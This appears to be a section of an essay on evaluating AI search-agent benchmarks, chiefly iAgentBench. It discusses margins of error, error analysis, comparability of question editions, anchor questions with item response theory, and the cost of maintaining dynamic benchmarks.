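For a score near 60% on 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.043$$

The margin of error for the difference between two such scores is about 6 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. On iAgentBench, LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma gained 15 to 18 points with search results, well above that margin. Claude gained 6.4 points, only just above it.

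Dammu and colleagues emphasize that Reflexion helped two models on iAgentBench and hurt two. LLaMA's gain of 9.6 points and Mistral's loss of 7.4 are larger than the margin, but Claude's gain of 3.4 and Gemma's loss of 2.2 could easily be due to chance. The ranking of the models with search results is also mostly uncertain. LLaMA scored clearly below Claude and Mistral, but the differences between the other pairs were too small to rank them. Reflexion helped much more on HotpotQA than on iAgentBench, and this difference holds even under cautious assumptions.

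Results for each question would narrow these margins. The margin on Claude's 6.4-point gain would be about 2.4 points if search results fixed 36 of its errors and caused 4, and about 4.9 points if they fixed 96 and caused 64. The published averages would be the same in both cases.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave a model passages containing the answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions it had got wrong closed-book. They then repeated the test with the model's earlier wrong answer stated confidently in the conversation. On 493 questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost 17 correct answers and gained 7 in the second run. The net loss of 2.0 points had a 95% interval of 0.2 to 4.1, so it is probably real. Treating the two runs as independent samples would have given a margin of error of about 3 points, too wide to detect the loss.

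The same experiment suggests one reason why Reflexion's effect varies between models. The earlier wrong answer lowered the score of Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, by 16.1 points, but lowered the other three models' scores by 2 points or less. Some models may stick to a wrong first answer even when they are given the right evidence.

### Missed pages, missed links and wrong keys

Dammu and colleagues release the findings, connectors and source passages behind each question so others can work out why a system failed. Suppose a system attributes the closure of Port Calder to a new law on port contracts, but the answer key lists the fuel subsidy cut as the cause. An auditor would first check the key against the source passages, then look for the supporting facts in the pages the system read.

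If those pages never mention the subsidy cut, the system missed a page. If they cover the cut and the walkout but don't connect the walkout to diesel prices, it missed the evidence for that link. If the pages contain all of this, the system failed to combine it. The auditor should look for the facts rather than particular web addresses, because a page outside the recorded slice may also contain them. The main fields in the release describe the questions, not the tested models' answers or search results, so the auditor would probably have to run the models again.

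*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler version of this for six agents on BrowseComp-Plus. It classes an error as a retrieval gap if the agent found none of the documents labelled as sufficient for the answer, and as a utilization gap if it found at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 52 to 64% of errors for five agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 69.2% and 68.6%, but most of Kimi's errors were utilization gaps, while most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps.

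The split depends on the counting rules. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it ran out of room for more text. When Liu and colleagues excluded unfinished runs, its share of retrieval gaps fell from 57% to 39%. An audit of iAgentBench would also need a stricter definition of successful retrieval, because one page may supply only half the evidence needed to answer a question.

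Agents sometimes miss pages that the search engine could have found. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 1,000 multi-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, with and without a checklist of unanswered sub-questions. Both versions searched the same passages with the same program. With the checklist, wrong answers attributed to a missing passage fell from 382 to 234, so the ordinary agent had evidently failed to search for passages that the program could find.

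Yet the total number of wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. Other errors, such as answering too early, largely replaced the missing-passage errors. Part of this shift comes from how the errors were labeled. When the checklist agent marked a sub-question as settled without the necessary passage, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error. The ordinary agent had no checklist, so they would usually have counted the same mistake as missing evidence. A fair comparison of systems on iAgentBench needs labels that apply equally to all of them.

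An agent can also find a page and not read it. Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of two agents' first search results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46% of runs. When the researchers put the decisive passage into Nemotron's instructions, Nemotron still kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs, and it gave no answer in those runs. An error analysis of agents therefore needs categories for unopened pages and for runs that end without an answer.

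Correct answers need checking too. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), which tests how financial AI systems retrieve evidence and diagnose causes, reports correct labels in 318 of 437 cases, but in 254 of the 318 the system hadn't retrieved all the necessary evidence. Picking the right label is easier than writing an answer, so the share may be lower on iAgentBench. But with closed-book scores this high, many correct answers on iAgentBench were probably also given without all the necessary evidence.

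### Giving models the evidence behind the key

The experiment lacks a condition in which models receive exactly the evidence behind the answer key. A model that answers wrongly with search results may therefore have failed to connect the themes, or it may never have had the evidence. Joren and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that the cause of errors varies between models. Larger models such as GPT-4o were very good at answering when the retrieved text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer when it wasn't. Smaller models often answered wrongly or declined to answer even with sufficient text. Claude and Gemma could therefore have similar scores on iAgentBench for different reasons.

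iAgentBench's saved data would support a series of conditions, each harder than the one before.

| What the model receives | What a lower score than in the row above would suggest |
|---|---|
| The findings and connectors behind the key | No row above: errors point to a wrong key, the grader or a failure to combine facts |
| The original passages behind them | Trouble extracting the facts from ordinary text |
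| All the pages in the recorded slice | Trouble picking out the evidence from other material |
| Only a search tool | Trouble finding or opening the pages |

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) uses a similar series of conditions, in which the model gets no supporting material, the key concepts, the relevant documents, or those documents mixed with distracting ones.

Results from other benchmarks suggest how much we could learn from the first two rows. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% on BrowseComp-Plus when given all the evidence documents. Chen and colleagues had people review the questions it missed, and the reviewers confirmed that the documents supported the answers, so the test also checked the answer keys. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages containing the answers to questions the models had missed closed-book, without reminding them of the earlier mistake. Three scored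 between 93.7 and 96.5%, similar to GPT-4.1's result, while Nemotron scored 73.2%.

Systems can fail even when they are given the evidence. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), supplying the evidence raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by more than 55 points, but every agent still did worse when the evidence was in another language. On *RECON*, a system given a complete map of how the relevant facts depended on one another scored only 54.2% on average, and 33.3% on questions about time constraints.

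If models scored about 95% on iAgentBench when given the findings and connectors, combining themes would not be the main difficulty, and most errors with search results would come from missing evidence or from the surrounding text. A score near 65% would support the claim that combining themes is hard, provided that people read the failures and found the answer keys correct. A high score seems more likely, because the evidence for each question is usually a few sentences plus an explicit statement of the link, and a majority of the judges has already accepted that it supports the answer.

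Testers should report these results separately for the questions each model missed closed-book. When comparing search methods, they could also use one answering model with little relevant knowledge. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) chose Qwen3-32B over a DeepSeek model for this reason. Without retrieval, Qwen correctly answered 18.6% of the paper's test questions, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek.

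Nobody appears to have published newer scores on iAgentBench. The iAgentBench project page, *Dynamic Benchmarking for Information Seeking Agents*, has no leaderboard, and the four tested models all date from 2025. The table at the start of this section is therefore a poor guide to how well current systems combine evidence. Newer models may also have learned about the events in the first edition during training, so testers would need to repeat the closed-book condition before drawing conclusions from a higher search score.

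## Comparing results from different editions

Every edition has new questions, so a higher score on a later edition could mean either a better system or easier questions that month. This casts doubt on premise 6, which is that scores from different editions can be compared.

Suppose an agent correctly answers 50% of questions about politics, 60% about business and 80% about sport, and these rates never change. The agent takes two editions of 500 questions each, and an election dominates the news in the second.

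| Topic | Accuracy | March questions | March correct | November questions | November correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 50% | 100 | 50 | 300 | 150 |
| Business | 60% | 200 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| Sport | 80% | 200 | 160 | 100 | 80 |
| Total | | 500 | 330 (66%) | 500 | 290 (58%) |

The agent loses 8 points without getting worse at anything. The margin of error for the difference between two such scores is about 6 points, so the drop would look like a real decline in ability.

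Testers could correct for this by giving each topic a fixed weight. If every topic counted for a third, the agent would score 63.3% both times. But this adjusts only for the topics that testers track. Questions about who won a race and how a coalition formed are both about politics, but one may be much harder than the other. Fixed weights also discard part of what the attention signal measures, since people probably want to know more about politics during an election.

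A simple model separates the system from the month:

$$s_{i,t} = \mu_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the score of system $i$ on edition $t$, $\mu_i$ is the system's average over many editions, $\delta_t$ is how much easier or harder than usual the edition is, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is luck in which questions came up. $\delta_t$ cancels out of the difference between two systems' scores only when both are tested on the same edition. Adding more questions to an edition reduces $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ but has no effect on $\delta_t$.

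### The construction policy as the benchmark

If the policy is the benchmark, as Dammu proposes, editions built by the same rules should be comparable. Similarly, monthly opinion polls are comparable even though they ask different people, because the sampling method stays the same and the population changes slowly. But the news can change almost completely in a month, so a fixed policy is a weaker guarantee that editions are comparable.

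Dammu and two colleagues tested the idea in an earlier benchmark, *Dynamic-KGQA* (2025). It uses YAGO 4.5, a public knowledge graph, instead of the news. A program takes a short Wikipedia text, looks up the text's entities in the graph, and extracts a small connected set of facts about them, called a subgraph. A language model then writes questions from those facts. To get new questions from the same subgraph, the program shuffles the order of the facts and makes the model's output more random.

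The researchers regenerated 2,000 test set items three times. In each comparison of two runs, about 84% of the questions were new and about 16% were paraphrases. Between 8 and 15 questions (0.4 to 0.75%) were identical, although the paper and the dissertation both report under 0.01%.

A classifier then sorted the questions into six topics, such as sport and politics, and the researchers compared the topic counts with a chi-squared test. For two runs of equal size, the statistic is

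$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(a_k - b_k)^2}{a_k + b_k}$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the numbers of questions on topic $k$ in the two runs. It is zero if the counts match exactly. With six topics, chance alone pushes it above about 11 only 5% of the time. The three comparisons gave values from 1.86 to 3.45, so the test found no sign of a difference.

Chi-squared grows with the number of questions, so the researchers also calculated Cramér's V, which doesn't. For two runs with $n$ questions in total, it is

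$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n}$$

V is 0 when the two runs have the same mix of topics and 1 when they have no topic in common. The largest value was $\sqrt{3.45/4000} \approx 0.029$, and Dammu treats anything below 0.1 as negligible. A V of 0.1 would have given a chi-squared of 40, so the test could easily have detected a shift of that size. In the invented example, V is about 0.41 for the March and November editions.

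This is good evidence that the topics matched, but a match was almost guaranteed because all three runs used the same 2,000 subgraphs. A subgraph about a footballer, for example, produces questions about sport in every run. The test shows that rewriting questions doesn't change their topics. The experiment didn't try choosing new topics, which a news benchmark has to do for each edition.

### Why matching topics doesn't establish matching difficulty

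Two runs on identical topics can differ in difficulty, because the same subgraph might support both a question that needs a single fact and one that needs a chain of three. Suppose a model answers 30% of the single-fact questions correctly and 15% of the three-fact questions. If three-fact questions make up 30% of one run and 50% of another, the model scores 25.5% on the first and 22.5% on the second, even if V is zero.

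The judge models in *Dynamic-KGQA* didn't rate difficulty, which Dammu considers too subjective for them. Comparing the same models' scores on all three runs would have been more direct. With 2,000 questions per run and accuracy around 25%, a difference of about 3 points would have been detectable. Neither the paper nor the dissertation reports accuracy by run.

Dammu and colleagues report no comparison of topics or scores between editions of iAgentBench. The nearest evidence comes from a benchmark of biological discovery. In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated questions from newly published paper abstracts in December 2025 and again in January 2026. They allowed at most 500 questions per field, and six of the 12 fields reached that limit in both months. In the other fields, the number of questions varied a lot between months. Physiology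 fell from 268 questions to 104, and mathematical and computational biology, the hardest field for the models, fell from 327 to 215.

Cramér's V for those two months is about 0.12, four times the largest value in Dynamic-KGQA, even with the limit in place. Losing hard questions would slightly raise a model's average even if the model had not improved. Yang and colleagues report consistent trends in both months, with the GPT-5 models ahead in nearly every field. This is some reason to trust rankings more than totals, although consistency across two consecutive months is an easy test to pass.

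### Whether the same rules produce the same test

Dammu describes iAgentBench's construction rules as "deterministic given a seed and a time window". This may be true of the formula that ranks seed queries, provided GDELT's records don't change, but it isn't true of the whole process, because a search engine can return different pages for the same query an hour later. Saving the pages removes that source of variation, but the language models add their own. iAgentBench's question writer uses the least random setting, but hosted models can still give different outputs. The order of the input also matters, which is why Dynamic-KGQA shuffles its facts. The same eight pages in a different order might produce a different question.

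The models in the policy also have to change eventually. Dynamic-KGQA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write its questions, and Dammu allows any sufficiently capable model to replace it. This lets a benchmark continue when a provider withdraws a model, but it weakens the claim that the policy is unchanged, since the new model may write harder questions. Designers could have the old and new models write questions from the same saved pages, then test the same systems on both sets.

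Benchmark developers could also build several editions for the same time window and test one system on all of them. If its scores ranged from 60% to 68%, a 4-point change between windows would mean very little.

### Testing old systems again

The most dependable remedy is to test old and new systems on the same new edition, because the comparison then doesn't depend on editions being equally hard. This takes a lot of testing. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) limit the *LiveBench* leaderboard to 50 models for this reason and plan to test them on about 200 questions a month, which is up to 10,000 answers. Under LiveNewsBench's limit of five searches and five page visits per question, those answers could require up to 100,000 searches and page visits.

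Old systems may also be unavailable or too expensive. *Dynamic-KGQA* used GPT-4o instead of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models from an earlier study because OpenAI was phasing those out by raising prices. Providers also sometimes update a model without changing its name.

An open-weight model avoids both problems because testers can keep a copy. It could serve as a fixed reference in every edition, although its search tool would also have to stay the same. Its training data would still get older. If it could answer some questions without searching in the first edition and none in the fifth, its score would fall even if the answers were equally easy to find by searching. Testers should therefore report its closed-book score for each edition.

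### Replacing a sixth of the questions

White and colleagues aim to replace about a sixth of LiveBench's 1,000 questions each month and keep the rest, so the whole set turns over in roughly six months. They mainly replace the oldest and easiest tasks, and they withhold the new questions for a month so that part of the test is always private.

After two updates, the average score of the models tested on every version had fallen by about 1.2%. The rank correlation between successive versions was above 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. White and colleagues conclude that the rankings stayed consistent while the test got harder.

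The correlation is less impressive than it looks. The first update only added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, so each new version shared nearly 90% of its questions with the one before. The 40 models also ranged from very small to very large, which makes their overall order hard to change.

Replacing only some of the questions mostly reduces the effect of differences in difficulty on the average score. If a sixth of the questions change and the average falls by 1.2 points, scores are about 7 points lower on the new questions than on the ones they replaced. If every question were replaced by one that much harder, the average would fall by the full 7 points. Partial changes also accumulate, so after about six updates the first and latest editions may have no questions in common.

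For a news benchmark, keeping questions for six months also gives them time to leak, as Humanity's Last Exam did within about five.

### Anchor questions and item response theory

School examiners also need to compare candidates who sat different papers. One method is to include some of the same questions in both papers. These shared questions are called anchors. Examiners then use item response theory to put all the results on one scale. In a common version of the theory, the probability that system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

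$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, $a_j$, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability.

For example, suppose two editions each have 450 new questions and the same 50 anchors. Agent X takes the spring edition and correctly answers 60% of the new questions and 60% of the anchors. Agent Y takes the autumn edition and correctly answers 60% of the new questions and 75% of the anchors. For simplicity, assume $a_j$ is 1 for every question and that the questions within each group are equally difficult.

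On the anchors, Y's odds of a correct answer are 3 to 1 and X's are 3 to 2, so Y's are twice as high. Under this model, the same ratio applies to any other question. Y's odds on the new autumn questions are 3 to 2, so X's would be 3 to 4, an accuracy of about 43%. Y is the better agent, and it scored its 60% on harder questions.

Fifty anchors are too few to be confident of this. The 15-point difference between 60% and 75% has a margin of error of about 18 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. Estimating each question's difficulty also requires many test-takers. An exam board may have thousands, but Dammu and colleagues tested four models.

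The anchors also have to stay secret. Suppose Y is no better than X, but its developer trained it on published anchors, which raised its anchor score from 60% to 75%. The calculation would wrongly show that the autumn edition was harder. Other systems tested on the autumn edition could then be overrated too.

A fixed set of questions brings back the problem that regeneration was meant to solve. The questions have to remain unseen for years, but testers send them to a model provider with every test, and agents may type parts of them into search engines. Keeping them secret also prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys.

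Anchors about news events would also become easier over time, even if nobody leaked them, because newer models may have learned about those events in training. Testers could remove anchors that a system answers without searching, but fewer anchors would remain each year.

### Rankings within one edition

The simplest approach is to publish a ranking for each edition and not compare scores across editions. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page says each LiveBench release has fixed tasks, which allows like-for-like comparisons. Separate rankings can't measure progress, because a system that ranks first twice may have improved greatly or not at all.

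A ranking from a single edition can also be fragile. In *Position*, Oh (2026) compared pairs of top models on ten leaderboards, including LiveBench. Oh checked whether the leader's advantage was more than negligible compared with its variation between tasks, whether the leader won over 60% of tasks, and whether it kept its lead after up to a fifth of the tasks were removed, starting with those most favourable to it. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check.

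These checks would suit a news benchmark if each topic counted as a task. An agent that led only because it did well on election questions would probably fail the last check.

### Answers that expire

Old questions are harder to reuse when their answers change. *DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) addresses this by attaching a date to each question. Every week, a program collects changes to Wikipedia infoboxes, the boxes of basic facts beside many articles, and a language model writes questions whose answers are the changed entries. To get the answer for a different date, the program looks up the last version of the page before that date.

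The correct answer to a question about the basketball player LeBron James's career points was 41,472 on 1 February 2025, 41,509 from 2 to 4 February and 41,540 on 5 February. A tester can therefore reuse the question with an up-to-date answer key with very little effort. The pipeline also adds about 3,000 questions a week, with at most 750 from any one of seven subject areas to limit changes in the mix of subjects.

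The answer key comes from Wikipedia as it stood on that date, so it may be out of date or contain an editor's mistake. Changing the date can also change the difficulty. Cheng and Dou note that a search may return pages that are too old or too new for the question, and yesterday's total may be much easier to find than the total on a particular day two years ago. The same question with two dates is therefore not a reliable anchor.

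iAgentBench can't borrow this method easily, because infoboxes, like Wikidata, rarely record causes. Its answers can still expire. "What government decision led to the closure of Port Calder in May?" becomes ambiguous if the port closes again the following May. Adding the year would prevent that. But if an official inquiry later finds that the dockworkers walked out for another reason, someone has to correct the key.

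### Rerunning, regenerating and auditing

People can return to a benchmark in three ways, which need different materials and support different conclusions.

| Activity | What it involves | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Giving an old edition to another system | The questions, keys and preferably the saved pages | How the system compares with others that took that edition |
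| Regenerating | Using the policy to make a new edition | A working attention signal, search engine and models | How systems perform on newer questions |
| Auditing | Checking the records of an old edition | The pages, extracted claims and judges' decisions | Whether its questions and keys were sound |

A rerun is fair only if the new system has had no more exposure to the questions or events than the old ones had. The rerun also needs working software. UK Government BEIS's implementation of *LiveBench* uses a modified copy of the original code because, according to its documentation, the original has problems with newer versions of Python.

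Regenerating questions from an old time window can produce different questions about the same events, so it isn't a rerun of the original edition. Auditing an edition's answer keys requires no new test results and remains possible after the edition is too old for testing. An audit could show, for example, that 10% of the answer keys behind a published ranking were wrong.

### The cost of upkeep

Dammu and colleagues list cost as a limitation of iAgentBench because every new edition requires rerunning the whole pipeline. Generating questions can be cheap (LiveNewsBench's cost $700), but each edition also adds the cost of having people retest old systems, review answer keys and repair software.

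If the maintainers stop releasing new editions, the last one becomes a static benchmark that people may keep using. This has happened with Freebase, a knowledge graph discontinued in 2015. Five of the six older question sets that Dammu compares with Dynamic-KGQA depend on it, so researchers still test new systems against facts more than a decade old.

A news benchmark would lose its value sooner, because new models' training data would cover its events. Publishing the code lets someone else take over the benchmark, but only while the attention signal, search service and suitable models are still available. Designers could also give each edition an expiry date, after which its scores would no longer count as evidence about newly released models.
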